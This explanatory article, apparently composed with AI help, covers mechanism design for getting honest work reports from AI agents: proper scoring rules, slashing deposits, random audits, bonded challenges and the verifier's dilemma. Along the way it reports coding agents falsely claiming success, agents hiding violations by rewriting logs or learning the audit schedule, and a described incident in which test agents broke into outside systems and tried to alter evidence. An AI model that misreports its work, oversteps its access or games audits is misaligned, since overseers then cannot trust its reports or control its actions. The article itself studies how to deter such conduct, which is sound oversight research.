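# Cross-Examination and Slashing Penalties as Ways to Elicit Honest Reports from AI Agents

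## What it means to make honesty an agent's best response

Cross-examination and slashing are two ways to get honest reports from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or running commands. In cross-examination, a rival agent questions the agent that made a claim and looks for contradictions in its answers. In slashing, an agent puts up a deposit and loses some or all of it if the overseer judges its report false. Both ideas belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested participants bring about the result the rule-writer wants, even though each knows things the rule-writer does not. Here the overseer writes the rules, and only the agent knows what it did and found.

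Suppose a company asks a coding agent to write a payment service and put the code through a security review. The agent briefly reports that the code passes. The overseer, an engineer who must decide whether to release the service, has little evidence besides this report. She could repeat the review, but that would take days and use up most of the time she saved by delegating.

Software developers are often in her position. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of the reports. They also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3 per cent of these overstated success.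 In one case, an agent said its fix would ensure that certain database tables existed. It had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every instruction it received. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

The 37 per cent may include innocent unsupported claims, so it is not a rate of lying. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) measures behaviour closer to deceit. Fourteen configurations of coding agents worked on small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished when it wasn't. Two configurations twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done, but most never did so in 12 runs. These were short artificial tasks, so the low count may not carry over to long sessions of real work.

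### Honest reports and accurate reports

A report is honest if the agent states what it believes, and accurate if it matches the facts. In the security review, an agent that ran every test, found nothing and reports a pass has reported honestly, even if the tests missed a flaw. If it skipped the tests and claims that the code passed them, its report is dishonest whether or not the code is sound.

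Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so experimenters need a working substitute. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's answer to neutral questions as its belief, provided the answer stays the same when they ask again. They then ask about the same matter in a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something else. They count a statement that differs from the belief as a lie, and a belief that differs from the truth as an inaccuracy. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before and have since been superseded, but the results show that accuracy is a poor proxy for honesty.

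Because of this distinction, no system of rewards can make an agent disclose a flaw that it missed. An overseer can only reward the agent for disclosing the flaws it found, and perhaps for searching harder.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

The economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes it, participants send messages, and a rule known in advance turns the messages into an outcome. In the security case, the possible messages are "passes" and "fails", and the outcome is whether the company releases the code and what the agent gets. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for the agent.

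An agent's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what everyone else does. The expected payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Suppose an overseer gives an agent 10 points for reporting "passes" and nothing for "fails", and never checks the report. The agent's best response is to report "passes" whatever its review found, since lying about a flaw gains it 10 points. Designers do not always notice that they have set up such a rule. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would return, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge gave it higher scores, although the predictions were no more accurate.

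Finding an agent's best response is more complicated when its payoff depends on another agent's report. Suppose the overseer assigns the same review to a second agent and gives each agent 10 points if their reports match. Each agent, whatever it found, thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other found the same. If the second agent reports honestly, the first expects 8 points from an honest report and 2 from a false one, so honesty is its best response. The same is true for the second agent if the first is honest. Honest reporting by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

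If the second agent always reports "passes", the first earns 10 points by doing the same and nothing by reporting a flaw. Always answering "passes" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it earns each agent 10 points, compared with 8 when both report honestly. The Royal Swedish Academy warns more generally that a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have worse ones, and that participants may end up in one of them.

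A dominant strategy does not have this weakness, because it is best whatever the others do. The overseer could make honesty dominant by repeating the whole review herself and paying each agent for agreeing with her result. As long as an agent expects her to find what it found, it does best to report its finding, and the other agent's report does not affect its payoff. However, this requires the overseer to do the work she set out to avoid.

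Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honest reporting is a best response, but they use the term for both a stronger and a weaker standard. Hurwicz required the stronger one, that honesty be a dominant strategy (best whatever the other agents do). Much of the later work requires less. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, requires only that honesty be best for an agent when all the other agents are honest. Payment for matching reports meets this weaker standard, but two agents can still collect the payment by always answering "passes". Han and colleagues also assume that agents are risk-neutral (they care only about the average reward) and myopic (they care only about the current round). Without the second assumption, an agent might accept a loss in one round to keep the overseer's trust in later rounds.

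The agent in the security case must do a review as well as report on it. In the model of Han and colleagues, an agent can avoid the effort of looking and submit a random answer. Even when the rules make honesty best for an agent that has done the review, skipping the review may be better still. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, therefore require a mechanism for AI agents to secure both honesty and obedience. It must also deter the double deviation, in which an agent misreports what it is and then disobeys the instruction that follows. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar standard, a "truthful and obedient" equilibrium, for agents that interact over many rounds.

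Bergemann and colleagues assume in their model that an agent can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, which helps the overseer. A capable agent can pretend to be less capable by doing badly on a test, but a weak agent cannot pass a test that is beyond it. In the security review, an agent can keep quiet about a flaw but cannot demonstrate a working attack on a flaw that does not exist. A report of "fails" can therefore come with proof that is easy to check, while a report of "passes" usually cannot.

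### Paying for a stated probability

The overseer could ask how likely it is that the code has no serious flaw, instead of asking for a pass or fail. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that declares itself 92 per cent confident in a change before committing it. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a reward or penalty from such a number and what later proves true. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one.

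The standard example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take an agent that believes there is a 0.7 chance that the code is sound:

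| Stated probability | Penalty if the code is sound | Penalty if it is flawed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column averages the two penalties with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For a stated 0.9, that gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 for an honest 0.7. Honesty is best for any true belief q, because the expected penalty for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when p = q. The second term reflects the agent's own uncertainty and does not depend on its report.

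If the penalty were the distance between p and y without squaring, the agent in the table would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 but only 0.30 by saying 1.0, so it would do best to claim certainty. Honesty is also a dominant strategy under the Brier score, because the penalty depends only on the agent's own number and the facts, not on what other agents report.

Small changes to a strictly proper rule can remove the incentive to be honest. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, rewards an agent with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. An agent that gave that outcome zero probability would suffer an infinite loss, so a natural fix is to treat any probability below, say, 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, includes a proof that the modified score is no longer proper. An agent that is 99.95 per cent sure now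 does slightly better by claiming certainty, because the floor limits its loss if it is wrong. The distortion is larger when the stated probability also determines whether the agent may go ahead. Lovén and colleagues prove that the agent can then gain by inflating it.

### When the true answer stays unknown

The overseer cannot compute (p − y)² until she knows y. Weather forecasters learn y just by waiting until the next day. Much the same is true of agents that forecast public events. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), applies the Brier score once the relevant prediction markets have settled. Waiting works less well for security flaws. A break-in next year would reveal that the code had a flaw, but a year without one would prove little, because attackers may have missed a flaw that was there. The engineer also has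 to decide about the release now.

She still has some sources of evidence, including occasional checks. She can repeat a few reviews, chosen at random so that the agent cannot tell which, and penalise any false report she finds. Whether this deters lying depends on how the penalty and the chance of detection compare with the gain from lying. She can also check a report without redoing the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an AI model to compare each claim in a report with the agent's own log. It scored 93 per cent on macro-F1, a measure that counts both missed falsehoods and false alarms against a detector. Such a tool can show that the agent never ran the tests it claims to have run, but it is much less help when the agent did carry out the review and missed something.

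Evidence against a false report can also come from a rival agent. If a second agent gains by showing that the report is false, it will look for the flaw or question the first agent until two of its answers conflict. The overseer then only has to examine one alleged flaw instead of the whole codebase, and a rival that has found a real flaw can demonstrate it.

Other agents' reports can also serve as evidence, even when those agents have no dispute with the first. Peer prediction scores a report by how well it helps to predict what others report, without reference to the true answer. Han and colleagues study this setting, where the truth is never revealed or is revealed in only a few rounds. As the example of matching reports showed, it is then easier to make honesty an equilibrium than to guarantee that agents will settle on it.

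### Where an AI agent's payoffs come from

A human contractor works for a fee, but an AI agent can face payoffs in two settings, training and deployment. During training, the payoff is a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. *AlphaBet*, for example, uses the negative Brier score as the reward for forecasting agents. Bergemann and colleagues point out that such rewards need not cost the designer any money, however large they are. In deployment, when the finished model is at work, the payoff is money or permissions, such as a deposit in an account that the agent controls or the right to keep running commands without asking. The coding agent could face both kinds of payoff, losing reward in training whenever it reported a pass on flawed code and later, in deployment, staking a deposit on its report.

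Both settings raise the question of what it means for an AI system to prefer one payoff to another. Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings. The first is literal: a system's preferences are its rewards, though they add that pretraining and later adjustments make these complex and opaque. The second treats "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent enough, an observer can describe it as if it were maximising something. A proof that honesty is a best response then applies to a model only to the extent that its choices are that consistent, and only if the payoffs in the proof are close to what the model appears to maximise.

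## Slashing: how large a penalty must be

The stake in a slashing scheme is whatever the agent can lose if the overseer judges its report false, usually a deposit. In the security review, the coding agent might deposit 60 points when it reports that the code passes, and lose them if the engineer later finds a serious flaw. That risk may lead the agent to prefer honesty even if the engineer checks only a few reports. The larger the stake, the fewer reports she needs to check.

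A penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it) exceeds the gain. The economist Gary Becker set out this argument in 1968 in work on law enforcement, and Gans and Holden (2026) restate it in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* A heavy penalty can therefore make up for rare inspection, but only up to a point with people, who have limited wealth to lose and may refuse to take part if the risk is too great. Both limits also matter for AI agents.

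### Slashing on blockchains

Slashing in its present form comes from proof-of-stake blockchains, where participants called validators deposit coins and vote on which version of the shared ledger is correct. A larger deposit gives a validator's vote more weight. A validator might hope to profit by backing two incompatible versions at once. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) proposed a system for Ethereum that takes the entire deposit of any validator that does this.

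Each vote in Casper is a signed message that names an earlier checkpoint in the ledger, a later one, and their positions in the sequence. A validator must not sign two different votes whose later checkpoints have the same position, or one vote that falls inside the span of another, such as a vote from checkpoint 3 to 5 alongside a vote from 2 to 7. Anyone who holds two votes that break either rule can submit them as evidence and receive a small "finder's fee". *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), a later paper that builds on the design, also describes one validator slashing another by offering proof of a violation.

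The two signed votes are enough to prove the offence. A program can compare their numbers without knowing which version of the ledger is right. Buterin and Griffith dropped two earlier rules so that a violation would not depend on the state of the ledger. An honest validator never signs such a pair unless its software malfunctions, so a large penalty poses little risk to it.

The deposit must also remain open to slashing for some time after a validator leaves. Casper holds a departing validator's coins for about four months and can still slash them during that time. Without the delay, a group of validators could withdraw their deposits and then sign conflicting votes with nothing at risk.

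A sentence such as "the code passes the security review" is much harder to judge. Usually no second message contradicts it, so the judge has to assess the code itself. The wording is also open to dispute, since an agent that ran a narrow set of tests might call that a review. A judge can therefore miss a false report or condemn an honest one. Some claims are closer to a validator's vote. For example, an overseer can compare "I ran all 212 tests" with a log that the agent cannot edit. It makes sense to attach the heaviest penalties to such claims. For the claim that the code is sound, the engineer may need to hold the deposit for months, because the agent loses nothing if a flaw is found after she returns it.

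### The deterrence condition

Four quantities determine whether a stake deters lying. G is how much more the agent gains from a false report than from an honest one, and S is the stake. The overseer slashes a false report with probability q, the detection rate, and an honest one with probability f, the false-slash rate.

Suppose first that the agent keeps its gain even if the overseer catches it, perhaps because it has already used the access that the false report won. Measured against an honest report that is never slashed, an honest agent expects −fS and a lying one expects G − qS. Honesty is better when −fS is greater than G − qS, which rearranges to:

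(q − f)S > G

In other cases the overseer can cancel the gain as well, for instance by withholding a bonus that she has not yet paid. A lying agent then enjoys G only if it escapes, so it expects (1 − q)G − qS. If the overseer never slashes honest reports, an honest agent expects zero, and honesty is better when:

qS > (1 − q)G

The table shows how large the stake must be when G is 10 and q is 0.2.

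| Does a caught liar keep its gain? | False-slash rate | The stake must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 50 |
| No | 0 | 40 |
| Yes | 0.05 | about 67 |

With no false slashing, a stake of 60 is enough to deter even a liar that keeps its gain, because it would expect to gain 10 and lose 12. The conditions assume that the agent is risk-neutral and that q and f do not depend on what other agents do. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but this no longer holds if the overseer relies on rival agents to do the checking, because the detection rate then depends on how hard they look.

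The detection rate q is the share of reviews the engineer audits multiplied by the share of hidden flaws an audit finds. If she audits one review in four and an audit finds 80 per cent of the flaws that the agent hid, q is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. However, the agent responds to the rate it expects. If it believes that q is 0.1, it expects to lose only 6 from a stake of 60 and still prefers to lie. An overseer therefore has a reason to announce her audit rate and keep to it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models applicants who can fake parts of their applications. The firm commits in advance to a detection rate for each kind of fake, which applicants treat as a known expected penalty.

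The same model includes a formula for several false claims made at once. If a lie requires three false claims and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The stake needed to deter a gain of 10 then falls from 50 to just over 20. An overseer can use this by asking for details, such as which tests ran and what they returned, because a false report then gives her more claims to check.

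### When honest agents lose their deposits

The engineer can tell whether the code has a flaw, but often not whether the agent knew of it. If she slashes whenever an audit finds a serious flaw, she will sometimes punish an honest mistake. Suppose that one in four codebases passed by an honest agent contains a flaw it missed. An audit that finds 80 per cent of flaws will then contradict 20 per cent of the honest reports it checks. Since she audits one report in four, she slashes 5 per cent of honest reports, so f is 0.05.

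The penalty still favours honesty, even though the engineer never has to judge what the agent believed. An agent that knows of a flaw expects an audit to contradict it 80 per cent of the time, while an agent that found nothing expects this 20 per cent of the time. Because audits do not perfectly separate the two cases, the stake must now exceed about 67, and at that level an honest agent expects to lose 0.05 × 67, or about 3.3 points, on every report. The agent, or the company that runs it, will decline the work unless it is paid at least that much. The overseer can pay this as a flat fee, regardless of the report or the audit result. Honest and lying agents then receive the same fee, so the deterrence condition does not change.

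Auditing less often does not lower the honest agent's expected loss of 3.3. If the engineer halves her audits, q falls to 0.1 and f to 0.025, so the stake must double to about 133. An honest agent then loses its deposit half as often but loses twice as much each time. A risk-averse agent would be worse off and would ask for more compensation. If audits were more accurate, contradicting only one honest report in 20 while still catching 80 per cent of the false ones, the stake would fall to about 53 and the honest agent's expected loss to about 0.7.

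The agent can also reduce the loss by reviewing more carefully. With the stake at 67, halving the number of flaws it misses saves it about 1.7 points a report, so it will search harder if it would accept less than that for the extra work. Unlike a penalty for proven lies alone, slashing for wrong reports rewards effort as well as honesty.

False alarms can also weaken detection. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to flag violations by firms. When people must review the flags and have too little time, the false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively the AI looks for violations. If 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a detector flags 80 per cent of false reports and 10 per cent of honest ones, it produces 40 correct flags and 95 mistaken ones. If the engineer has time to review only 60 flags, chosen at random,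 she will catch about 18 of the 50 false reports, a detection rate of 36 per cent. If the detector still flagged 80 per cent of false reports but only 2 per cent of honest ones, there would be 59 flags. She could review them all, and the detection rate would be 80 per cent.

### When the agent has little to lose

An agent cannot lose more than it has, which economists call limited liability, so its stake cannot exceed its balance. Suppose the coding agent's account holds 30 points and the false-slash rate is 0.05. The condition (q − 0.05) × 30 > 10 then requires a detection rate above about 0.38, nearly twice the engineer's present 0.2. If she cannot detect lies that often, she can reduce the gain from lying instead. With a stake of 30 and a detection rate of 0.2, the gain must be below 4.5, so she might give the agent's report less weight or release the code to only a few customers at first.

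Backing many reports with one deposit has a similar effect. Suppose an agent submits ten reports at once, each lie gains it 10 points, and there is no false slashing. If each report has its own deposit of 70 points, lying in all ten gains the agent 100 points but loses it 140 on average. If a single deposit of 70 covers all ten reports, the agent can lose it only once. The overseer has about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one lie, so the expected loss is only about 62 points, which is less than the 100 the agent gains by lying in every report.

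The overseer could instead offer a bonus that the agent forfeits if slashed. This gives an agent without savings something to lose, but it is expensive. At a false-slash rate of 0.05, she would have to pay an honest agent about 63 points a report on average to create a stake of 67, whereas compensation of 3.3 points is enough with a deposit.

During training, penalties and bonuses are numbers in the reward, so neither the agent's wealth nor the cost of a bonus need limit the penalty. Gans and Holden rely on this in their model. They also warn that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its actions, so experiments must test whether agents respond to the loss.

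### Lies that no penalty can deter

An agent may have several lies to choose from, each with its own gain and chance of detection. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, derives the smallest penalties that make honesty the best choice in such a case. In the paper, an insurer covers damage by AI agents and asks the operator, the firm that deploys the agent, which model it is using. More reliable models get better terms, so an operator may name a reliable model and deploy a worse one. The insurer watches how often the deployed model produces unusable output or attempts something destructive, and fines the operator if the record does not fit the declared model.

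The insurer does not know the operator's true model, so it can only attach a fine to each possible declaration. Chen proves that honesty is a dominant strategy if and only if the fine for each declaration is at least the highest ratio of gain to detection probability among the operators that might falsely make it. Suppose two kinds of operator might falsely declare model A. One would gain 30 and has a 0.6 chance of detection, which requires a fine of at least 50. The other would gain only 10 but has a 0.1 chance of detection, so the fine must be at least 100. The smaller fraud requires the larger fine because it is much harder to detect. At exactly 100, the second operator is indifferent between honesty and lying, and at any smaller fine it would do better by lying.

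The required fine grows without limit as detection becomes rarer. For a gain of 10, it is 1,000 at a detection rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 at 0.1 per cent. If the detection rate is zero, no fine is large enough, because the expected fine is always zero. Chen therefore has to assume that the insurer has some chance of detecting every profitable misreport. Where this assumption fails, the insurer can improve its checks, stop offering the declaration that operators exploit, or accept that some operators will lie.

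Chen also assumes that the insurer never fines an honest operator. If honest operators are sometimes slashed, the condition is (q − f)S > G, so no stake is large enough once the detection rate q falls to the false-slashing rate f, even if q is still above zero. Suppose the coding agent claims that it considered two other designs before choosing this one. If it would leave behind the same evidence whether or not it had considered them, the overseer will condemn true and false versions of the claim equally often, and a larger stake will only raise the cost of taking part. Chen's model also has a separate condition for participation. After the premium and other charges, an honest operator must be at least as well off as it would be without the contract.

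An agent may also escape a penalty by producing nothing that anyone can judge. In Chen's insurance scheme, operators pay a charge for risky actions, but the insurer never prices a command that is too garbled to run. If the insurer treats such failures as safe behaviour, an operator can save money by using an unreliable model. In an example Chen calculates from test data and assumed business values, the operator loses about 5,800 per step with a reliable model and 500 with one whose commands always fail. A fee of about 5,300 for each failed command removes the advantage. The 100 per cent failure rate is an extreme case based on six pilot runs, and the same model failed about 36 per cent of the time in a larger test. In the security review, the penalty for a vague or unreadable report should be no smaller than the penalty for a clear one.

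### When agents can hide the evidence

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer sets the detection rate, but an agent that can edit logs or disguise its actions can lower it. In a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Gans and Holden model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. For example, it might rewrite its command history or carry out a step in a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. They find that more auditing deters some violations and makes the remaining ones better hidden.

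A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an audit finds 80 per cent of false reports, but an agent can spend 4 points on concealment and cut this to 20 per cent. The stake is 50, a caught liar keeps its gain, and there is no false slashing. The agent picks whichever way of lying costs it less:

| Share of reports audited | Expected cost of an open lie | Expected cost of a hidden lie | What a liar does | Chance of catching it |
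|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | Lies openly | 8% |
| 25% | 10 | 6.5 | Hides the lie | 5% |

At the lower audit rate, the stake deters any agent whose gain is below 4. The higher rate also deters those with gains between 4 and 6.5. Agents with more to gain still lie, but they now pay to hide it, and the overseer catches a smaller share of them than before. She therefore cannot use a drop in detected lies to measure how much lying has stopped. Gans and Holden show that an agent that keeps violating the rules can also do more harm to outsiders than before.

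Rare audits can still be enough. To deter a gain of 10 in this example at an audit rate of 25 per cent, the stake must exceed 120, since a hidden lie brings 6 points after the cost of concealment and has a 5 per cent chance of detection. With a stake of 3,000, auditing slightly more than 1 per cent of reports would do. Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can make authorised behaviour the best response for every type of agent under three conditions:

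- Evidence of a violation remains even after the agent tries to conceal it.
- The agent cannot find out before it acts whether the overseer will audit it.
- The penalty can grow as large as necessary, and is not limited to losing the reward for the task.

If the 4 points were enough to erase all the evidence, a liar who gained 10 would keep 6, regardless of the size of the stake or how often the engineer audited. She would have to make concealment harder, for example by storing the logs where the agent cannot reach them, or reduce the gain from lying.

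Keeping the draw secret matters just as much. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for controlling long-lived AI assistants, includes a scheduler that randomises which claims to check, on the grounds that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that games the system. Suppose the coding agent can spend 2 points to learn whether the engineer will audit its next report. It can then lie only when no audit is coming, so it never loses its stake. If a lie gains it 10 points, this plan is profitable unless she audits at least 80 per cent of reports, however large the stake. Gans and Holden prove that such a minimum audit rate exists in their model. Schemes that combine rare audits with severe penalties are the most exposed to this kind of spying.

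The third condition fails whenever an agent that cheats can lose no more than the reward it was cheating to get. Consider a task that the agent cannot complete honestly, with 10 points for success and nothing for admitting failure. If detection merely cancels the 10 points and the overseer catches nine false claims in ten, a false claim of success still earns 1 point on average, while an honest admission earns nothing. A penalty beyond the lost reward would correct this, and so would credit for admitting failure. The credit would have to exceed 1 point in this case, or 8 points if the overseer caught only one false claim in five. Credit that high could tempt an agent to give up on tasks it could have completed with effort.

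Gans and Holden apply these conditions to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents earned credit only for submitting the correct answer strings, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. The agents expected to be disqualified for cheating, so they could lose no more than the credit for the task, and those that thought they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. Many had obtained the answers by unauthorised means but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on their methods. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Investigators observed attempts to alter the evidence, but evidence of the main violation survived them. Gans and Holden therefore blame the small penalty and the grader, which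 was worth learning about because OpenAI had fixed it in advance. They made this interpretation after the event, and it leaves open whether a larger penalty would have stopped the agents.

An overseer may also want an agent that has already broken a rule to say so. The obvious way is to impose a lower penalty if the agent confesses, but this can conflict with deterrence. Suppose the violation gains the agent 10 points, which it keeps, and staying silent carries an expected penalty of 6. The agent will confess only if the penalty for confessing is below 6, but a penalty that low makes the violation worthwhile. Gans and Holden find that a sufficiently large penalty for carrying on after the violation can resolve the conflict, provided that the agent would have to give up enough to carry on without leaving evidence.

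## Bonded challenges: paying someone to catch false reports

So far the engineer has audited reports herself and chosen how often to do it. If she pays others to look for false reports, the detection rate depends on how much they can earn by looking. In a bonded challenge, anyone may object to a report by putting up a deposit. They lose the deposit if the objection fails and receive part of the reporting agent's stake if it succeeds. The engineer then needs to examine only the disputed reports.

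### How a challenge runs

Suppose the coding agent reports that the payment service passes its security review, and deposits 40 points. The report is provisional until a challenge window closes, perhaps after a week. A second agent reads the code, finds what looks like a way around the login check, and deposits 10 points along with a description of the attack. The engineer tries the attack. If it works, the first agent loses its 40 points. The challenger gets its 10 back plus 20 of the 40, and the engineer destroys the other 20, for a reason explained below. If the attack fails, the challenger loses its 10 points, some of which might go to the first agent for defending itself. If nobody objects before the window closes, the report stands and the first agent recovers its deposit.

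Without the second deposit, a challenger could object to every report without risking anything, and the engineer would have to check them all again. Suppose 5 per cent of reports are false. A blind challenge then wins 20 points one time in 20, so a deposit of just over 1 point is enough to make it unprofitable. If the engineer also wrongly upholds one in ten challenges to honest reports, the deposit has to be about 3.4 points.

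Challenges of this kind are common on optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a main blockchain and post only the results there. The results stand unless someone challenges them in time. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the validators who are supposed to check the results. With little or no stake of their own, they would rather check at random and risk a penalty than pay to find out whether a result is right. The challenge window also has to be long. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) points out that an unchallenged false claim could let its author steal everything the rollup holds. In the security review, a longer window gives rivals more time to find a flaw but delays the release.

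### Halving a disputed computation

The engineer can try out an attack quickly, but other disputes could take her as long to settle as the original work, for instance when two agents disagree about the result of a calculation that ran for days. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a way for a weak computer to settle such a dispute. The computer gives the job to several servers and can work out the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name.

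A small sum shows the idea. An agent adds up eight numbers and reports 38, and a challenger says the answer is 36. Both have kept their running totals:

| Number added | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's total | 3 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 21 | 29 | 30 | 38 |
| Challenger's total | 3 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 21 | 27 | 28 | 36 |

The referee asks both sides for their fourth total. They agree on 17, so the error comes later. They disagree on the sixth total but agree on the fifth, which leaves only the sixth step in dispute. The referee adds 6 to 21, gets 27 and rules for the challenger. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so eight steps take three questions, a million take about 20 and a billion about 30. The liar cannot avoid exposure by choosing its totals cleverly. Both sides start from the same numbers and end with different answers, so their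 totals must first differ at some step, and the liar's version of that step is wrong.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, used this method in Truebit, a design for a computing market on Ethereum. In a real computation, the machine's entire memory takes the place of the running total. That is too much to send, so the agent that did the work publishes a hash of the memory at several points. A hash is a short fingerprint that commits the agent to the contents without revealing them. The challenger names the first fingerprint that differs from its own, and they repeat the process between that fingerprint and the one before it until a single step remains. The agent then reveals only the few pieces of memory that the step uses. Whoever fails to answer in time loses.

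All this works only if two honest runs of the computation agree at every step. If they can differ by chance, the search may end at a harmless difference and the referee may punish an honest agent. Runs of AI models often differ because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded. *Verde* (2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning and includes a software library that makes the calculations repeatable. It still needs one honest participant, and it leaves open how to pay for checking. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea from checking a computation to judging the quality of a model, again with two competing parties, one of whom is honest.

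In the security review, the engineer could use this method to settle what the test suite returned, but not whether the tests were good enough.

### Re-running a language model

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) applies bonded challenges to language model outputs. An operator puts up a stake, runs the model, and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. During the challenge window, anyone can demand a re-run. A committee, chosen in proportion to stake, then repeats the request and compares the two answers byte by byte. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee's votes confirm a match, the operator loses its stake, and the challenger and the committee each receive a share.

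The committee can settle a challenge by comparing outputs only because the system fixes everything that might change them, including the software versions, the type of chip and the seed for random choices. In 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, every output matched. No outputs matched between an older and a newer type of chip, so an operator that honestly ran the right model on the wrong chip would lose its stake. One honest checker is enough to notice fraud, but dishonest committee members with just over a third of the votes could condemn an honest operator, and Alves and colleagues have to assume that no such group exists.

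A matching re-run shows that the operator used the model it said it used, but not that the answer is true. If the coding agent's model wrote "the code passes" without running any tests, the re-run would produce the same false sentence and the committee would confirm it. An agent's work also depends on what its tools return, which a re-run of the model cannot reproduce. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of tool calls.

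They argue that lying is unprofitable at any reasonable probability of a challenge. They use the earlier deterrence condition for a liar that loses its gain when caught, so a stake of 40 deters lying for a gain of 10 if the probability of a challenge is above 20 per cent. (Their payoff diagram gives the threshold as G/S, or 25 per cent, which is too high.) They take this probability as given, but somebody has to find it worthwhile to check that often.

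### The verifier's dilemma

Suppose a checker pays c = 1 point to examine a report and always finds a lie if there is one. It then receives a share α = 0.5 of the stake, or 20 points. The agent gains 10 points from a lie, but only if nobody checks. Measured against an honest report that nobody examines, the payoffs are:

| | Agent is honest | Agent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker examines the report** | Agent 0, checker −1 | Agent −40, checker +19 |
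| **Checker does nothing** | Agent 0, checker 0 | Agent +10, checker 0 |

If the checker always examined reports, the agent would never lie. The checker would then lose a point on every report and find nothing, so it would do better to stop checking. But then the agent would do better to lie, which would make checking worthwhile again. This is the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove that no choice of rewards and penalties removes it under three conditions: the checker loses something by checking, it can answer only "success" or "fail", and an honest report always passes. When the agent is honest, the checker can then answer "success" without looking, and nobody can tell that it skipped the check.

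The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side randomizes. The agent lies just often enough that checking breaks even. If it lies in a fraction p of its reports, a check earns 20p on average and costs 1, so p is 1/20, or 5 per cent. The checker examines just enough reports that lying breaks even. If it examines a fraction x of them, a lie earns 10(1 − x) − 40x on average, which is zero when x is 20 per cent. The checker therefore leaves four-fifths of the false reports unexamined, so 4 per cent of all reports are undetected lies.

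Larger stakes help, but they do not end the lying:

| Stake | Reports checked | False reports | False reports that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| 80 | 11% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 400 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

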